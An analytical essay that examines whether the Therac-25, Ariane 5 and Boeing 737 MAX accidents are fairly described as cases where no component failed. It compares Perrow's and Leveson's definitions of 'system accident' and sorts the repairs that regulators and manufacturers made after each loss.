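Daniels and Tudor make the best-known statement that the MCAS software was correct, and the official reports largely support it. According to KNKT, the specification allowed at most 2.5 degrees of stabiliser movement in one activation. The BEA's figures show that the first activation on Ethiopian 302 moved the stabiliser 2.5 degrees, from 4.6 to 2.1 units. On Lion Air 610, the first activation lasted 10 seconds, about as long as a full movement takes. KNKT describes the repeated activations as normal behaviour for the software version then in use. The recorded behaviour matches the specification, but that is not an independent check of the code.

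The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) appears to contradict Daniels and Tudor. The report, based on an 18-month investigation by the committee's Democratic staff, has a part headed "MCAS Did Not Meet Its Own Design Requirements". The heading conflicts with the claim about the software only if "requirements" means the programmers' specification, which the code appears to have followed. On both flights, MCAS violated any reasonable requirement for the system as a whole, such as not making the aircraft harder to control, because the code followed its specification.

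### How Boeing arrived at the specification

Aircraft manufacturers grade each possible malfunction by how bad its effects would be. The grade determines how rare the malfunction must be and how thoroughly engineers must analyse it. Boeing graded an unintended activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major", meaning it might reduce the pilots' control or increase their workload. According to KNKT, a major malfunction may occur at most once in 100,000 flight hours, and a "hazardous" one, the next grade up, at most once in 10 million.

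Only the two highest grades, hazardous and catastrophic, required a fault tree and a systematic study of what each single failure would do. Boeing had given an unintended activation of MCAS a lower grade, so it did neither. The makers of the Therac-25 had drawn a fault tree but left programming errors out of it. KNKT thought the study of single failures would have drawn attention to MCAS's dependence on one sensor.

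KNKT also estimated how often such a sensor fails. By the time of the Lion Air crash, about 250 MAX aircraft had flown a total of about 500,000 hours. Each aircraft has two sensors, so the one failure KNKT counted gives a rate of one per million sensor-hours. That is a tenth of the limit for a major malfunction, but ten times the limit for a hazardous one.

A rate calculated from one event is very uncertain. The count also leaves out the broken coil in the same aircraft's original sensor and two malfunctioning sensors that Southwest Airlines replaced in the three weeks before the crash, according to a newspaper report cited in *Still Not Fixed*. But not every malfunction produces a false high reading. Boeing recorded 25 stick shaker activations across all 737s in 17 years and more than 240 million flight hours, mostly because of angle-of-attack failures. That is about one in 10 million flight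 hours, close to the limit for a hazardous malfunction. KNKT had a better argument, independent of these figures, that a hazardous malfunction should not depend on a single sensor.

Boeing based the grade of "major" on simulator tests. In the early design, MCAS could move the stabiliser by 0.6 degrees. Boeing later extended MCAS to lower speeds and raised the limit there to 2.5 degrees. Boeing's pilots had tested an unintended movement of 0.6 degrees in the simulator, but not one of 2.5. They also did not simulate a false sensor reading, which would also have triggered the stick shaker and caused conflicting airspeed readings. Engineers and test pilots discussed repeated activations but judged them no worse than a single one, because they expected pilots to undo each movement before the next.

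Boeing followed FAA guidance in assuming that pilots would respond within 3 seconds. In that time MCAS moves the stabiliser 0.81 degrees, about a third of a full movement. The captain of Lion Air 610 reacted to the first activation in under 2 seconds, but he pulled the control column, and MCAS ran for 10 seconds before he used the trim switches. Boeing had expected pilots to use the switches straight away to relieve the force on the column. Disabling the interlock had made the column less effective.

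The same aircraft had survived the same fault the night before, on a flight from Denpasar to Jakarta. The crew took 3 minutes and 40 seconds to recognise that the stabiliser was moving by itself and switch off its electric motor, even with help from a third pilot in the cockpit, who warned them that the aircraft was diving. When the captain switched the motor back on, the nose-down movements returned almost at once, so he switched it off again and flew on to Jakarta with the stick shaker running. He did not mention the stick shaker or the motor switches in the maintenance log.

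The next morning, the captain did not switch off the motor, but he kept control by trimming the nose up after each activation. He then handed control to the first officer without explaining how much trimming the aircraft needed, and the first officer's corrections were too short. At the end, the recorded force on the control column was 103 pounds, above the regulatory limit of 75.

Boeing's specification could keep the aircraft safe after a false reading only if pilots fully reversed every unwanted movement. In Jackson and Zave's formula, that is an assumption about the environment, and it was false of the crews on both accident flights. KNKT considered Boeing's reliance on trained procedures inappropriate because the transition course for the MAX did not repeat the training for a runaway stabiliser. No cockpit warning connected the nose-down movements with that procedure, either. As with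 Ariane 5, one could instead call the problem a gap, here between the MCAS specification and pilot training.

Whether Boeing described MCAS as a new function or as part of an existing system helped determine how closely the FAA examined it. According to minutes of a 2013 Boeing meeting, quoted in a 2021 letter to the FAA from members of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, there might be more certification work and pilot training "if we emphasize MCAS is a new function". The employees at the meeting planned to describe it outside the company as an addition to the existing speed trim system. An international review team set up by the FAA later concluded that disconnected groups at the agency had each received only fragments of information about MCAS. The team thought that a full description would probably have led to a special review, which would probably have identified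 the danger that the stabiliser could overpower the elevators, the surfaces that pilots move with the column.

### The alert that did not work

The 737 MAX's display software, unlike MCAS, clearly departed from its specification. It was supposed to show the message "AOA DISAGREE" on both pilots' displays if the two angle-of-attack readings differed by 10 degrees or more for 10 seconds. Boeing's requirements made this alert standard on every aircraft, but the software delivered to Boeing activated it only if the airline had bought an optional angle-of-attack indicator. About 20 percent of airlines had. Lion Air had not, so the message never appeared, even though the readings differed by 21 degrees.

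Boeing discovered the mistake in August 2017, decided that the missing alert did not affect safety, and scheduled the correction for 2020. A Boeing employee authorised to act on the FAA's behalf agreed to the delay. According to the House letter, Boeing kept building aircraft without a working alert, which affected more than 80 percent of the fleet, and did not tell the FAA or the airlines until after the Lion Air crash. Dan Elwell, then acting head of the FAA, wrote to the committee in 2019 that safety regulations did not require the alert, but that once it was part of the approved design, it had to work on every aircraft built to that design.

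The alert would probably not have helped the pilots much. Its procedure told them that their airspeed and altitude readings might be wrong, but listed no action to take. Boeing called the alert supplementary information, and a company safety review after the crash again found that its absence was not a safety issue. The House committee wrote that it had raised the matter because of what it showed about accountability, not because it thought the missing alert affected safety.

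KNKT nevertheless counted the missing alert among the nine factors that contributed to the crash. It reasoned that if the message had appeared on the flight from Denpasar, the crew could have reported it, and the engineers in Jakarta would have had a reason to check the new sensor. The captain would probably have included it in his report, because he included the similar messages about disagreeing airspeeds and altitudes, although he left out some other important warnings. Boeing's assessment considered what the alert could do for pilots, so it does not answer KNKT's argument about maintenance.

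Most of the MAX aircraft Boeing delivered did not comply with their own approved design, which also complicates one of the House committee's arguments. Its 2020 report noted that both Boeing and the FAA had suggested that the MAX's certification complied with regulations, and it treated two crashes of a "compliant airplane" as evidence that the regulations were flawed. Even so, the rules that allowed MCAS to depend on one sensor may well have been flawed.

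### Whether a part failed

The two crashes give different answers, and for Ethiopian 302 the answer partly depends on what hit the sensor, if anything did.

| Part | Did it break? | Did it depart from its specification? |
|---|---|---|
| Left sensor, Lion Air 610 | No sign that it did | Yes, it read about 21 degrees too high |
| Left sensor, Ethiopian 302, if a bird hit it | Yes | Only if it was supposed to survive such a blow |
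| Left sensor, Ethiopian 302, if electrical faults disabled it | Yes | Yes, or the wiring supplying it did |
| MCAS software | No | No departure found |
| Display software, Lion Air 610 | No | Yes, the required alert did not appear |

Reading A, that no part broke, may be true of Lion Air 610. The aircraft's original sensor had broken and been replaced before the flight. The replacement was never found, but it appears to have been miscalibrated rather than damaged. Reading A is false for Ethiopian 302, since both sides agree that part of the sensor stopped working and disagree only about why.

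Reading B, that no part departed from its specification, is false for Lion Air 610 because both the sensor and the display software departed from theirs. For Ethiopian 302, it is false if EAIB is right about production defects. If a bird tore off the vane instead, the sensor may have met its specification until the impact, and the break would not make it nonconforming if the buyer never asked for a vane that could withstand birds. Under this better-supported explanation, reading B could be true, unless the Ethiopian aircraft was among the 80 percent missing the alert.

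The statement that no component failed is thus false of the 737 MAX. Either a part broke or a part did not conform, and Lion Air 610 had two nonconforming parts. The claim is much stronger when limited to MCAS, whose code appears to have done what the programmers were instructed to make it do. But even MCAS failed under the definition used by Avižienis and colleagues, because Boeing intended it to act when the angle of attack was high, and it acted when the angle was normal. Its specification did not adequately describe that intention, since it treated one sensor's reading as the angle itself. People who say "the software worked correctly" also overlook the display software.

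Reading C, that no single part's fault was enough, has official support. The House committee's staff wrote that the crashes "were not the result of a singular failure, technical mistake, or mismanaged event". Molloy (2019), in *Lion Air Flight 610*, quotes the Indonesian investigator Nurcahyo Utomo as saying that all nine contributing factors had to happen together. His claim is stronger than the definition in KNKT's report, which also counts factors whose absence would only have made the accident less likely or less severe. The missing alert is a factor in this weaker sense, because nobody knows whether the engineers in Jakarta would have acted on an alert.

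The stricter test for reading C assumes that everything else was as the designers expected, and Boeing expected pilots who would fully reverse each movement of the stabiliser. With such pilots, neither false sensor reading would have caused a crash, so reading C comes out true, but it does so because Boeing expected so much of them. A manufacturer could pass this test after almost any accident by assuming that the crew would correct whatever went wrong. KNKT described the design as vulnerable to a single sensor failure. These reports describe three flights on which MCAS acted on a false reading, and the only one that landed had a third pilot in the cockpit who warned the other two.

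## Two meanings of "system accident"

Leveson has called the loss of Ariane 5 a system accident. The sociologist Charles Perrow coined that term, but he gave it a different meaning in *Normal Accidents* (1984). His meaning excludes accidents in which nothing failed, which are the purest examples of Leveson's.

### Perrow's definition

Perrow wrote that system accidents "involve the unanticipated interaction of multiple failures". In a component failure accident, one or more failures are "linked in an anticipated sequence". *Book Review*, a text for students at Ohio University, quotes both definitions and explains that both kinds of accident start with the failure of a part. An accident with ten failures can still be a component failure accident if each one led to the next as engineers would expect.

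Perrow's model case was Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania where four things went wrong within 13 seconds in March 1979:

1. Two pumps in the secondary cooling system stopped.
2. Emergency pumps started, but they were pushing against valves that had stayed closed since maintenance two days earlier.
3. A relief valve opened to lower the pressure in the reactor, then stuck open.
4. A light on the control panel made it look as if the valve had closed, when all it showed was that the valve had received the signal to close.

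Perrow writes in *Accidents, Normal*, an encyclopedia entry on his theory, that the operators could easily have handled any of these failures alone. The combination misled them into cutting back the emergency cooling water, as their training required, and more than half of the core melted.

Perrow counted design, equipment, procedures, operators, supplies and materials, and environment as components that can fail, according to a page of extracts from the book's 1999 edition, *normal accidents, Charles Perrow, 1999* (2022). A bad design decision is therefore a failure in his sense, even if every device works as its maker specified.

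Perrow also thought system accidents were rare. American nuclear plants filed about 3,000 event reports a year. He estimated that a tenth of them described accidents, and that 5 to 10 percent of those were system accidents. That makes 15 to 30 system accidents a year, or at most 1 percent of reports.

In the encyclopedia entry, Perrow denied that the Challenger, Bhopal, Chernobyl and Exxon Valdez disasters were truly system accidents. He argued that all four were clearly avoidable and that designers, managers and workers had made large mistakes in each. In the typical system accident, he wrote, nobody did anything seriously wrong, a condition that does not appear in the 1984 definition.

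### Leveson's definition

In *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004), Leveson credited Perrow with the term but used it for accidents that arise in the interactions among components "rather than in the failure of individual components". She put "multiple and cascading failures" in the opposite category, component failure accidents. Taken literally, her definition excludes Three Mile Island, the accident Perrow had created the category to describe. In a footnote to *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) acknowledge part of the difference. They write that Perrow focused on accidents resulting from failures, but that accidents can also result from working components that interact unsafely.

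*Engineering a Safer World* (Leveson, 2011) uses the clearer name "component interaction accident" and gives the Mars Polar Lander as an example. When the spacecraft's legs unfolded during the descent, they produced brief false signals, as expected. The software engineers had been told that such signals meant the craft had landed, so the software shut down the engines too early and the craft crashed. The legs and the software had both met their requirements.

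The tank with 25 litres of room above its sensor is an even simpler case. It overflowed although both parts met their specifications. Leveson would call the spill a component interaction accident. Perrow could not call it a system accident, because his definition requires several failures that interact, and there were none. Even if he counted the designer's missing calculation as a design failure, there would be only one.

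Leveson's wording leaves some doubt about whether an accident with a failed part can be a system accident in her sense. A slide on system accidents in her lecture *Software System Safety* (2004) reads, "No components may have 'failed'", which could mean either that there might be no failed components or that there must be none. Her 2011 book supports the first reading, since it says that in component interaction accidents "there may be no failures". But she also contrasts these with component failure accidents, as if each accident belonged to only one type. This makes the 737 MAX crashes hard to classify, because they involved both a bad sensor and an unsafe interaction.

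### Leveson's current position and STAMP

Leveson wrote in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026) that many losses still result from component failures, but that interactions among components "all independently working as designed" are becoming more common and more important. Her main example is a 2014 explosion at a Shell chemical plant in Moerdijk, the Netherlands. Workers had replaced the catalyst in a reactor and were warming it with ethylbenzene. Everyone believed the two substances could not react. Tests had once shown this, but the catalyst's composition had since changed and nobody had repeated the tests.

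The substances did react and produced gas. An automatic device closed the gas outlet to keep liquid out of the flare system, as its designers had intended. This trapped the gas, and the reactor exploded. Leveson notes that no physical controls failed. Perrow could find several failures in the same events, because his list includes design and procedures. For instance, the reactor had too few temperature sensors, and operators without the necessary experience wrote the start-up instructions.

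Leveson's accident model, STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), covers accidents with and without failed parts. It treats safety as a problem of control. Engineers set constraints, such as a maximum pressure in a reactor, and a controller, which may be a person or a program, must keep the system within them. The controller chooses its actions using a process model, which is its information about the system's current state, and feedback keeps that information up to date. A loss can occur if the feedback is false or missing, if the controller's rules are wrong, or if a part such as a valve breaks.

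All three accidents fit this model because each involved a controller with false information. The Therac-25's program in Tyler had the prescription wrong, Ariane 5's flight computer had the rocket's orientation wrong, and MCAS on the 737 MAX, the only one of the three with a bad sensor, had the angle of attack wrong.

### The three accidents under each definition

The table uses Perrow's 1984 and Leveson's 2011 definitions. In it, the Therac-25's program counts as one component, and so does each of Ariane 5's inertial units.

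| Accident | System accident in Perrow's sense? | Component interaction accident in Leveson's sense? |
|---|---|---|
| Therac-25, Tyler | Yes. A coding error, missing interlocks and an obscure error message combined in a way nobody had foreseen | No. The program missed edits that its own code was meant to catch |
| Therac-25, Yakima, 1987 | Yes. A counter error and missing interlocks combined, and the console showed no dose | No. The program skipped a check that it was meant to make |
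| Therac-25, other three overdoses | Unknown. Nobody established what failed | Unknown, for the same reason |
| Ariane 5 | Yes, if each bad design decision counts as a failure. An unprotected conversion, a needless routine and a shutdown rule combined | Yes. The inertial units followed a specification that did not suit the rocket |
| 737 MAX, Lion Air 610 | Probably. Boeing had considered false activations, but not their combination with other false warnings and incomplete corrections by pilots | Partly. MCAS followed its specification, but the sensor did not |
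| 737 MAX, Ethiopian 302 | Probably not. Lion Air 610 had already shown how a false reading could lead to a crash | Partly. MCAS followed its specification, but the sensor stopped working |

Of the three accidents, the Therac-25 fits Perrow's definition best and Leveson's least well. Ariane 5 fits Leveson's best, but Perrow's less well. Perrow also excluded "final accidents", such as a wing breaking off in flight, because operators can do nothing to change their course. He might have excluded Ariane 5 for that reason, since it broke up about two seconds after losing guidance, with nobody on board.

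If we add Perrow's later condition that nobody did anything seriously wrong, probably none of the three accidents counts as a system accident. AECL included no independent turntable check, the Ariane partners left trajectory data out of the specification, and Boeing did not test a full unintended MCAS movement in a simulator.

The entries for the Therac-25 in Leveson's column depend on how she defines failure. In 2011 she defined it as a component's inability to perform its intended function, judged against requirements "either specified or assumed". On this definition, the Tyler software failed, even though nobody has found a written specification. In 2026 she wrote that software does not "fail" unless the computer hardware does, and that it leads to losses when it does exactly what its developers intended. The Tyler software does not fit this description, because the hardware was sound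 but the program did not do what its developer intended.

The Ethiopian sensor is also harder to classify than the table suggests. Leveson says that a car's brakes have not failed if the driver applies them too late to stop, because whether a part has failed depends on the conditions engineers designed it for. By this reasoning, a sensor that lost its vane to a bird did not fail either, unless its specification covered bird strikes. The crash would then be a component interaction accident, even though the sensor was physically damaged. This may be consistent, but it would strike an airline mechanic as a strange use of "failure".

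### The boundary problem

The entries also depend on where we draw component boundaries. If we treat Ariane 5's inertial unit as a single component, it did what its specification required, so the loss of the rocket was a component interaction accident. It is hard to find the several failures that Perrow's definition requires, because the main event was the loss of two identical units for the same reason.

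Now suppose we divide the unit into a processor, a program and a shutdown rule. The processor worked correctly, but Perrow can now count the program's unprotected conversion and the shutdown rule as two failures that interacted, which makes the loss a better example of his kind of system accident. It becomes a worse example of Leveson's kind if we judge the program and the rule by whether they did what the rocket needed, but remains a good one if we judge them only by whether they met their specifications.

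Ladkin described the general problem in 1999, using the Airbus A320's flight-control computers as an example. If two of them stopped because each was waiting for a message from the other, neither would have failed individually, so an investigator would call this an interaction failure. But an investigator who treated the pair as one component would call it a component failure. Ladkin concluded that whether something counts as an interaction failure can depend on how the system is divided into components.

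He also argued that connections are parts of a system, using an example from the computer scientist Leslie Lamport. Two boxes each send a zero when they receive a zero, and otherwise send nothing. If we connect each box's output to the other's input, a zero may circulate forever, but if we connect the inputs to each other and the outputs to each other, nothing can happen. Since the same two boxes can form two different systems, a list of the boxes does not fully describe either one. *Perrow's 'System Accidents'*, a short commentary on the book, similarly suggests that the interface between two parts is a part.

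Ladkin counts specifications as components too. If we accept both of his additions, every accident involves at least one faulty component. The fault in the Mars Polar Lander would be in the software's specification, and the fault in the tank would be in how its two specifications fitted together.

Leveson's category is still meaningful, but investigators have to fix the component boundaries before they apply it. The natural choice is the division that the builders used when they wrote their specifications. A supplier built Ariane 5's inertial unit to a separate specification, so treating the unit as one component is not arbitrary. Once the boundaries are fixed, whether every component met its specification while the system violated its requirement is a matter of fact. The result is less clear for MCAS, because Boeing did not treat it as a separate system.

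### Could any accident fail to qualify?

Perrow's and Leveson's definitions of "system accident" both exclude the 1966 accident at the Fermi reactor in Michigan. A piece of zirconium sheet metal broke loose and blocked the flow of coolant, and some of the fuel melted. Perrow classed this as a component failure accident, and it is also one under Leveson's definition.

But Leveson and Turner used a looser definition, which required only complex interactions, when they wrote in 1993 that most accidents are system accidents. The Fermi accident fits that definition easily. A safety committee had insisted on adding the metal, which did not appear on the blueprints, and the operators had no clear procedure for what followed. Almost any accident would fit if an investigator looked into its history, so Leveson and Turner's claim is true in this loose sense but tells us very little.

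STAMP is broader still, because it can describe any broken part as a control problem. In *A Systems-Theoretic Approach to Safety in Software-Intensive Systems*, Leveson describes the Challenger disaster this way, saying that the rubber seals "did not adequately control" the release of gas. If a loss occurred, the controls did not prevent it, so no accident could show that STAMP was wrong. Investigators learn something only when they identify the constraint that the system violated and explain why nothing enforced it.

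Perrow's definition excludes far more accidents, but it can be hard to apply. *Organisational accidents and resilience organisations*, a report from the Norwegian research institute SINTEF, applies it to a rail accident at Åsta in Norway. The case looks like a component failure accident, because one error was enough to cause a catastrophe and people knew that trains sometimes passed red signals. But the traffic controllers had no effective way to contact the train crews, so the system lacked the central control it needed. SINTEF could not make a strong case that Åsta was clearly a system accident in Perrow's sense.

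### Hopkins and Three Mile Island

The Åsta analysis draws on Perrow's wider theory of why some systems are prone to system accidents. Such systems have interactive complexity, meaning their parts can affect each other in ways that people did not plan or cannot see, and tight coupling, meaning trouble spreads quickly and there is little slack to contain it. Perrow argued that complex systems need decentralised control, because only the people closest to the equipment can work out what is happening, while tightly coupled systems need centralised control, because the response must be fast and coordinated. No organisation can fully provide both, so a system with both properties will eventually have an accident, however hard people try, which is why Perrow called such accidents "normal".

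Andrew Hopkins, a sociologist who studies industrial disasters, argued in 1999 that Perrow's theory explains very little. According to SINTEF's summary, he found that most recent major accidents came from problems other than a mismatch between a system's properties and its degree of centralisation. Perrow could accept this finding, since he also thought system accidents were rare. He wrote that the word "normal" described a property of the system and was "not a statement of frequency". This protects the theory from Hopkins's evidence, but it also makes the theory hard to disprove. If a system runs for decades without such an accident, Perrow can always say that it has not happened yet.

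A better reply, from SINTEF, is that the theory can be useful even for systems that are not extremely complex. For example, the theory implies that a railway needs detailed central rules because its trains cannot steer around each other. An interview study of Norwegian railway staff gave this some support.

Hopkins later argued that even Three Mile Island was not a normal accident, because management failures could explain it. Perrow's own account provides some support for this argument. Three of the four failures had happened before, and Perrow wrote that people at all levels of the company did not seem to have tried very hard to prevent accidents.

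Perrow's answer was that an accident would have happened eventually even if the managers had tried to prevent one. That claim about how the plant would have fared under better managers does not show what caused the 1979 accident. He was also inconsistent. He did not count Bhopal and Chernobyl as system accidents because people there had made large, avoidable mistakes. If the managers at Three Mile Island were as careless as Hopkins thought, the same rule would exclude that accident too.

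Perrow's stronger argument concerned what the operators could have known. The plant's designers had not imagined that pockets of steam could produce misleading readings, or that the zirconium around the fuel could react with water. Better managers might have prevented the individual failures, but they could not have trained operators to recognise a situation that the designers had never considered. Under the 1984 definition, an accident is a system accident if several failures interacted in an unanticipated way, whatever caused each one, so Three Mile Island qualifies even if Hopkins was right about its managers. Hopkins's argument is more effective against the claim that the accident was inevitable.

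### Useful rather than true

Leveson presents STAMP as a useful model of accidents, not the only correct one. In the slides for her talk *A True Sociotechnical Approach to Safety in Complex Systems*, she writes that there is "no right or wrong model, only comparative effectiveness and usefulness". Her example is the 737 MAX, though she notes that she is speculating because the accident reports were not yet available. Boeing's chief executive had described the crashes as a chain of events that a software fix could break. Leveson asked whether MCAS depended on a single sensor simply because one engineer made a random mistake, and whether competition with Airbus had affected management's decisions. A model that leads investigators to ask such questions may be worth using even if no accident could prove it wrong.

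If accident models are tools, as in this defence, then calling Ariane 5 a control problem is a way of describing the loss rather than a discovery about it, and an engineer who describes it as a chain of events has not made a mistake. The number of accidents that fit STAMP is also not evidence for the model, because it was built to fit all of them.

The defence also does not cover the claim that no component failed. Once we have fixed the boundaries and defined failure, that claim is either true or false, however useful it may be. Leveson relies on such facts herself. In her 2011 book, she rejects as "not true" the assumption that accidents will not occur if components do not fail. The Mars Polar Lander is a counterexample to that assumption only if its legs and software met their requirements.

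Judging models by their usefulness requires measuring it. Leveson wrote in her 2026 paper that very few scientific studies had compared STPA, the hazard analysis method based on STAMP, with HAZOP, a method commonly used in the chemical industry.

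## Whether the label changes what gets repaired

Leveson describes accident models as tools. If accident descriptions are tools too, we can judge the phrase "no component failed" by the repairs it leads to. The practical argument for the phrase is that engineers should stop calling these accidents component failures, because people who do so will repair the component or add a spare, and that would not have been enough in the Therac-25, Ariane 5 and 737 MAX accidents. Leveson and Turner argue similarly that if software error caused the Therac-25 accidents, the only ways to prevent more are to build perfect software or to keep software out of such machines. They find both conclusions too pessimistic.

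The argument depends on how people react to a word and on what the machines needed. The repairs are evidence about both.

### Therac-25: from a taped key to hardware interlocks

AECL first responded to the Tyler overdoses with a workaround. In a letter of 15 April 1986, it told hospitals to remove the cap from the cursor-up key and tape the switch beneath it open, so that operators could not use the key to edit prescriptions. The FDA objected that the letter described neither the defect nor its hazards.

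In June AECL sent the FDA a six-item plan. One item corrected the missed edit. Another added a circuit that would stop the beam after a single pulse above a fixed limit, whatever the software was doing. So even the first plan, sent seven months before anyone knew about the counter error, proposed more than correcting the faulty code.

AECL had not yet installed these changes when the second Yakima patient received his overdose in January 1987. Correcting the Tyler error would not have helped him, but AECL's quality assurance manager said the planned changes as a whole would have prevented the accident. That is doubtful, because the new circuit read signals from the chambers that measured the dose, and the turntable was in the one position that had no chamber.

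In February the FDA called the plan insufficient and demanded a hardware interlock on the turntable. It also named two more software faults. If an operator tried to edit a prescription after typing the command for the beam, some of the editing keys turned the beam on. If the prescribed dose was very low, the program could replace it with a stored value without alerting the operator.

The final plan, in July 1987, corrected both known errors and added two shutdowns, one in software and one in hardware, that would stop the machine after a single high pulse. A separate sensor would show the turntable's position, and the beam could not start with the turntable in the field-light position or between positions. Operators could no longer dismiss a dose fault by pressing P. The plan also contained 23 other software changes.

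AECL then hired a consultant to inspect the code as part of a new safety analysis. The consultant found no faulty path in the routines for scanning and energy selection, but the routines were too complex to give much confidence that they were sound. AECL therefore backed them up with interlocks that did not depend on the computer.

### Ariane 5: fourteen recommendations

The Lions board made 14 recommendations and wanted most of them carried out before the next flight. It asked the project to switch off the alignment routine immediately after lift-off and to run only the software needed in flight. It also said that sensors should never stop sending their best estimates, that specifications and test requirements should include the trajectory, and that engineers should test the complete system with as much real equipment as possible.

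Most of the board's recommendations concerned how people worked. It wanted reviews to include outsiders and to examine the substance of arguments, not just check that verifications had been done. It also asked the partners to cooperate more openly, with "clear cut authority and responsibility". The board did not recommend that the supplier protect the conversion that had overflowed, but it did ask for a check of every variable's range, which would have led engineers to that conversion.

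### 737 MAX: from one sensor to two

The first repair after the Lion Air crash changed the pilots' instructions. On 7 November 2018 the FAA ordered airlines to add the runaway stabiliser procedure to the flight manual for pilots to follow after a false sensor reading. Ethiopian 302 crashed four months later.

Regulators grounded the fleet, and in November 2020 the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2020) required permanent repairs. The new software activates MCAS only if both angle-of-attack sensors call for it. If they differ by more than 5.5 degrees for a set time, the software disables the speed trim system, including MCAS, for the rest of the flight. The sensors differed by 21 degrees on Lion Air 610 and by about 59 on Ethiopian 302, both well over the limit.

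MCAS is now limited to activating once each time the angle of attack becomes too high, and it must not move the stabiliser so far that pilots can't control the aircraft's pitch with the column alone. The two flight control computers also check each other's commands. The FAA required separation of some wiring, a working "AOA DISAGREE" alert, a sensor test on every aircraft and new crew procedures. Pilots also had to train in a simulator, which Boeing had wanted to avoid.

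Some commenters on the plan, including families of those who died on Ethiopian 302, objected to keeping MCAS or wanted more redundancy so that it would still work after a failure. The FAA replied that the aircraft can fly and land safely without MCAS, so a single failure may disable it. A function that is essential to safe flight and landing must survive such a failure.

This reasoning explains why the Ariane and MAX repairs were opposite. The Ariane board told engineers to keep a sensor sending data even when the data was doubtful, because a rocket without attitude data is lost. The FAA accepted a system that shuts itself off when its sensors disagree, because the aircraft can fly without that system. The right repair depended on what the rest of the system would do without the component, which engineers could not have learned from knowing whether the component had failed.

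### The third source of data

When two sensors disagree, a computer can detect that one is wrong but not which. The European regulator, EASA, therefore suggested adding a third source to settle disagreements, and the FAA opposed this, according to Cyprus Mail (2021). The third source could be software instead of another vane, and EASA's head, Patrick Ky, told Fortune (2020) that a software-based sensor would take 20 to 24 months to develop. EASA dropped the request when it allowed the 737 MAX to fly again in January 2021, because Boeing had promised better monitoring of faults within two years.

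The upgrade took more than five years. Boeing's *Key 737 MAX upgrade to ease pilot workload* (2026) describes five software monitors that check whether each vane behaves as it should in a given phase of flight. For example, a vane should turn briefly to a high angle as the aircraft lifts off and return to near zero as it gains speed. Another monitor checks for a very high reading and a loss of current to the vane's heater, the signs of a bird strike that the NTSB and the BEA attributed to an impact on Ethiopian 302. If a vane fails a check, the software blocks its data or substitutes a default value, and the pilots see a message identifying the failed side. They can also pull a new switch to silence the stick shaker.

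The monitors should catch some errors that a comparison of two sensors can't. Suppose a technician set both vanes 21 degrees too high. The difference between them would be zero, so the 2020 software would not detect a fault, but a monitor that checks for a reading near zero should reject both. Boeing says its engineers searched several million flight records and that the monitors would have caught every past sensor failure. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show how the monitors would handle a kind of failure that is not in the records.

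The first aircraft certified with the system was the 737 MAX 10, on 20 October 2026 (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10*). A US law quoted in the FAA's *Implementation of Required Safety Enhancements on Boeing 737 MAX Airplanes* (2025) requires the system or an equivalent on every new MAX from October 2027 and on every MAX in operation from October 2029, more than ten years after the second crash. *Canada closes in on final approvals for first Boeing 737 Max 10* (Johnsson and Slutsken, 2026) reports that on 3 December 2026 the first MAX 10 had not yet been delivered and was waiting for Canadian approval. An older MAX relies on comparing two sensors until its airline retrofits it.

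### Sorting the repairs

A repair can change four things. It can correct a part that does not do what its builders intended. It can change an interface, meaning what passes between components or between a machine and its operators. It can change a specification, so that a part has a different job. Or it can change an organisation, including its testing, training and approval. A new interlock counts here as an interface change because it can block a command passing between components.

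| What changed | Therac-25 | Ariane 5 (recommended) | 737 MAX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part | Missed edit and counter error corrected, with other errors found in review | None | "AOA DISAGREE" alert corrected, wiring separated, sensors tested |
| Interface | Hardware shutdown, turntable sensor and interlocks, clearer error messages | More data sent to the ground after a failure | Two sensors compared, computers check each other, five monitors, stick shaker switch |
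| Specification | Dose faults end treatment, fewer editing keys, software stops the beam after one high pulse | Alignment off after lift-off, sensors keep sending data, exceptions confined, trajectory included | One MCAS activation per event, limited stabiliser movement |
| Organisation | Test plan, safety analysis, new manuals | System tests, software reviews, outside reviewers, clear responsibility among partners | Simulator training, new procedures, stricter rules for flying with faulty equipment, better safety assessments at Boeing |

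By this count, nine of the Ariane board's 14 recommendations concern organisation, four concern the specification and one concerns an interface. Some entries could be classified differently. For instance, switching off the alignment routine could count as correcting a part, because it required changing the routine's code. Reclassifying a few entries would still leave corrected parts a minority of the repairs in all three cases.

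The Therac-25 provides the clearest evidence that repairing the part was not enough, because a second bug injured a patient after AECL had found the first. On the 737 MAX, calibrating the sensor correctly would have saved Lion Air 610 but not Ethiopian 302, whose sensor went wrong for another reason.

For Ariane 5, the answer depends on whether the repair is meant to prevent only the same accident or similar ones too. Protecting one conversion would have saved Flight 501, but a similar accident could still have happened, because the repair would have left two other variables unprotected and kept the rule that any exception in flight must shut down the unit.

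The argument that spares are the wrong remedy holds for Ariane 5, where both units had the same design fault, but it is harder to apply to the 737 MAX. The central repair there was to make MCAS compare readings from two sensors, one of which was a spare it had not been using. This is the traditional defence against a failed component, and it was the right one here because a component had gone wrong.

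### Does calling it a component failure narrow the repair?

The label affected the repair in 1985, when AECL blamed a microswitch for the Hamilton overdose and left the software errors in place. The people who decided the later repairs also described components as faulty, but they asked for much more than corrected components. The FDA blamed the Therac-25's software but demanded a hardware interlock. Lions and the Ariane 5 inquiry board blamed software errors, but most of their recommendations concerned reviews, tests and organisation. The FAA's 2020 directive describes the danger as a false reading from a single sensor, but it doesn't order airlines to replace the sensors.

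In all three cases, an outside body pressed for wider repairs. When AECL could decide on its own, it proposed putting tape on a key and making what the FDA's memo quoted as a "simple software fix". A company with no regulator watching may stop once it has found a faulty part. So these records don't rule out that the label affects what gets repaired in ordinary incidents, which rarely have a public inquiry.

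EASA's *Boeing 737 MAX Return to Service Report* (2021) suggests a better explanation for wide repairs. EASA started with MCAS but soon asked what else could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. It found that damage to one bundle of wires could do this. The wiring was an ordinary nonconformance, since it broke existing rules on keeping wires apart, but it had played no part in either crash. EASA's pilots then flew some of Boeing's failure scenarios in a simulator and got different results from those Boeing had recorded. EASA concluded that the weaknesses in how Boeing had developed MCAS "were not an isolated case".

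EASA found these problems by starting from the danger and working back to everything that might cause it. An investigator can do the same even when a part plainly broke, so the method doesn't depend on agreeing that no component failed.

### The case against the label

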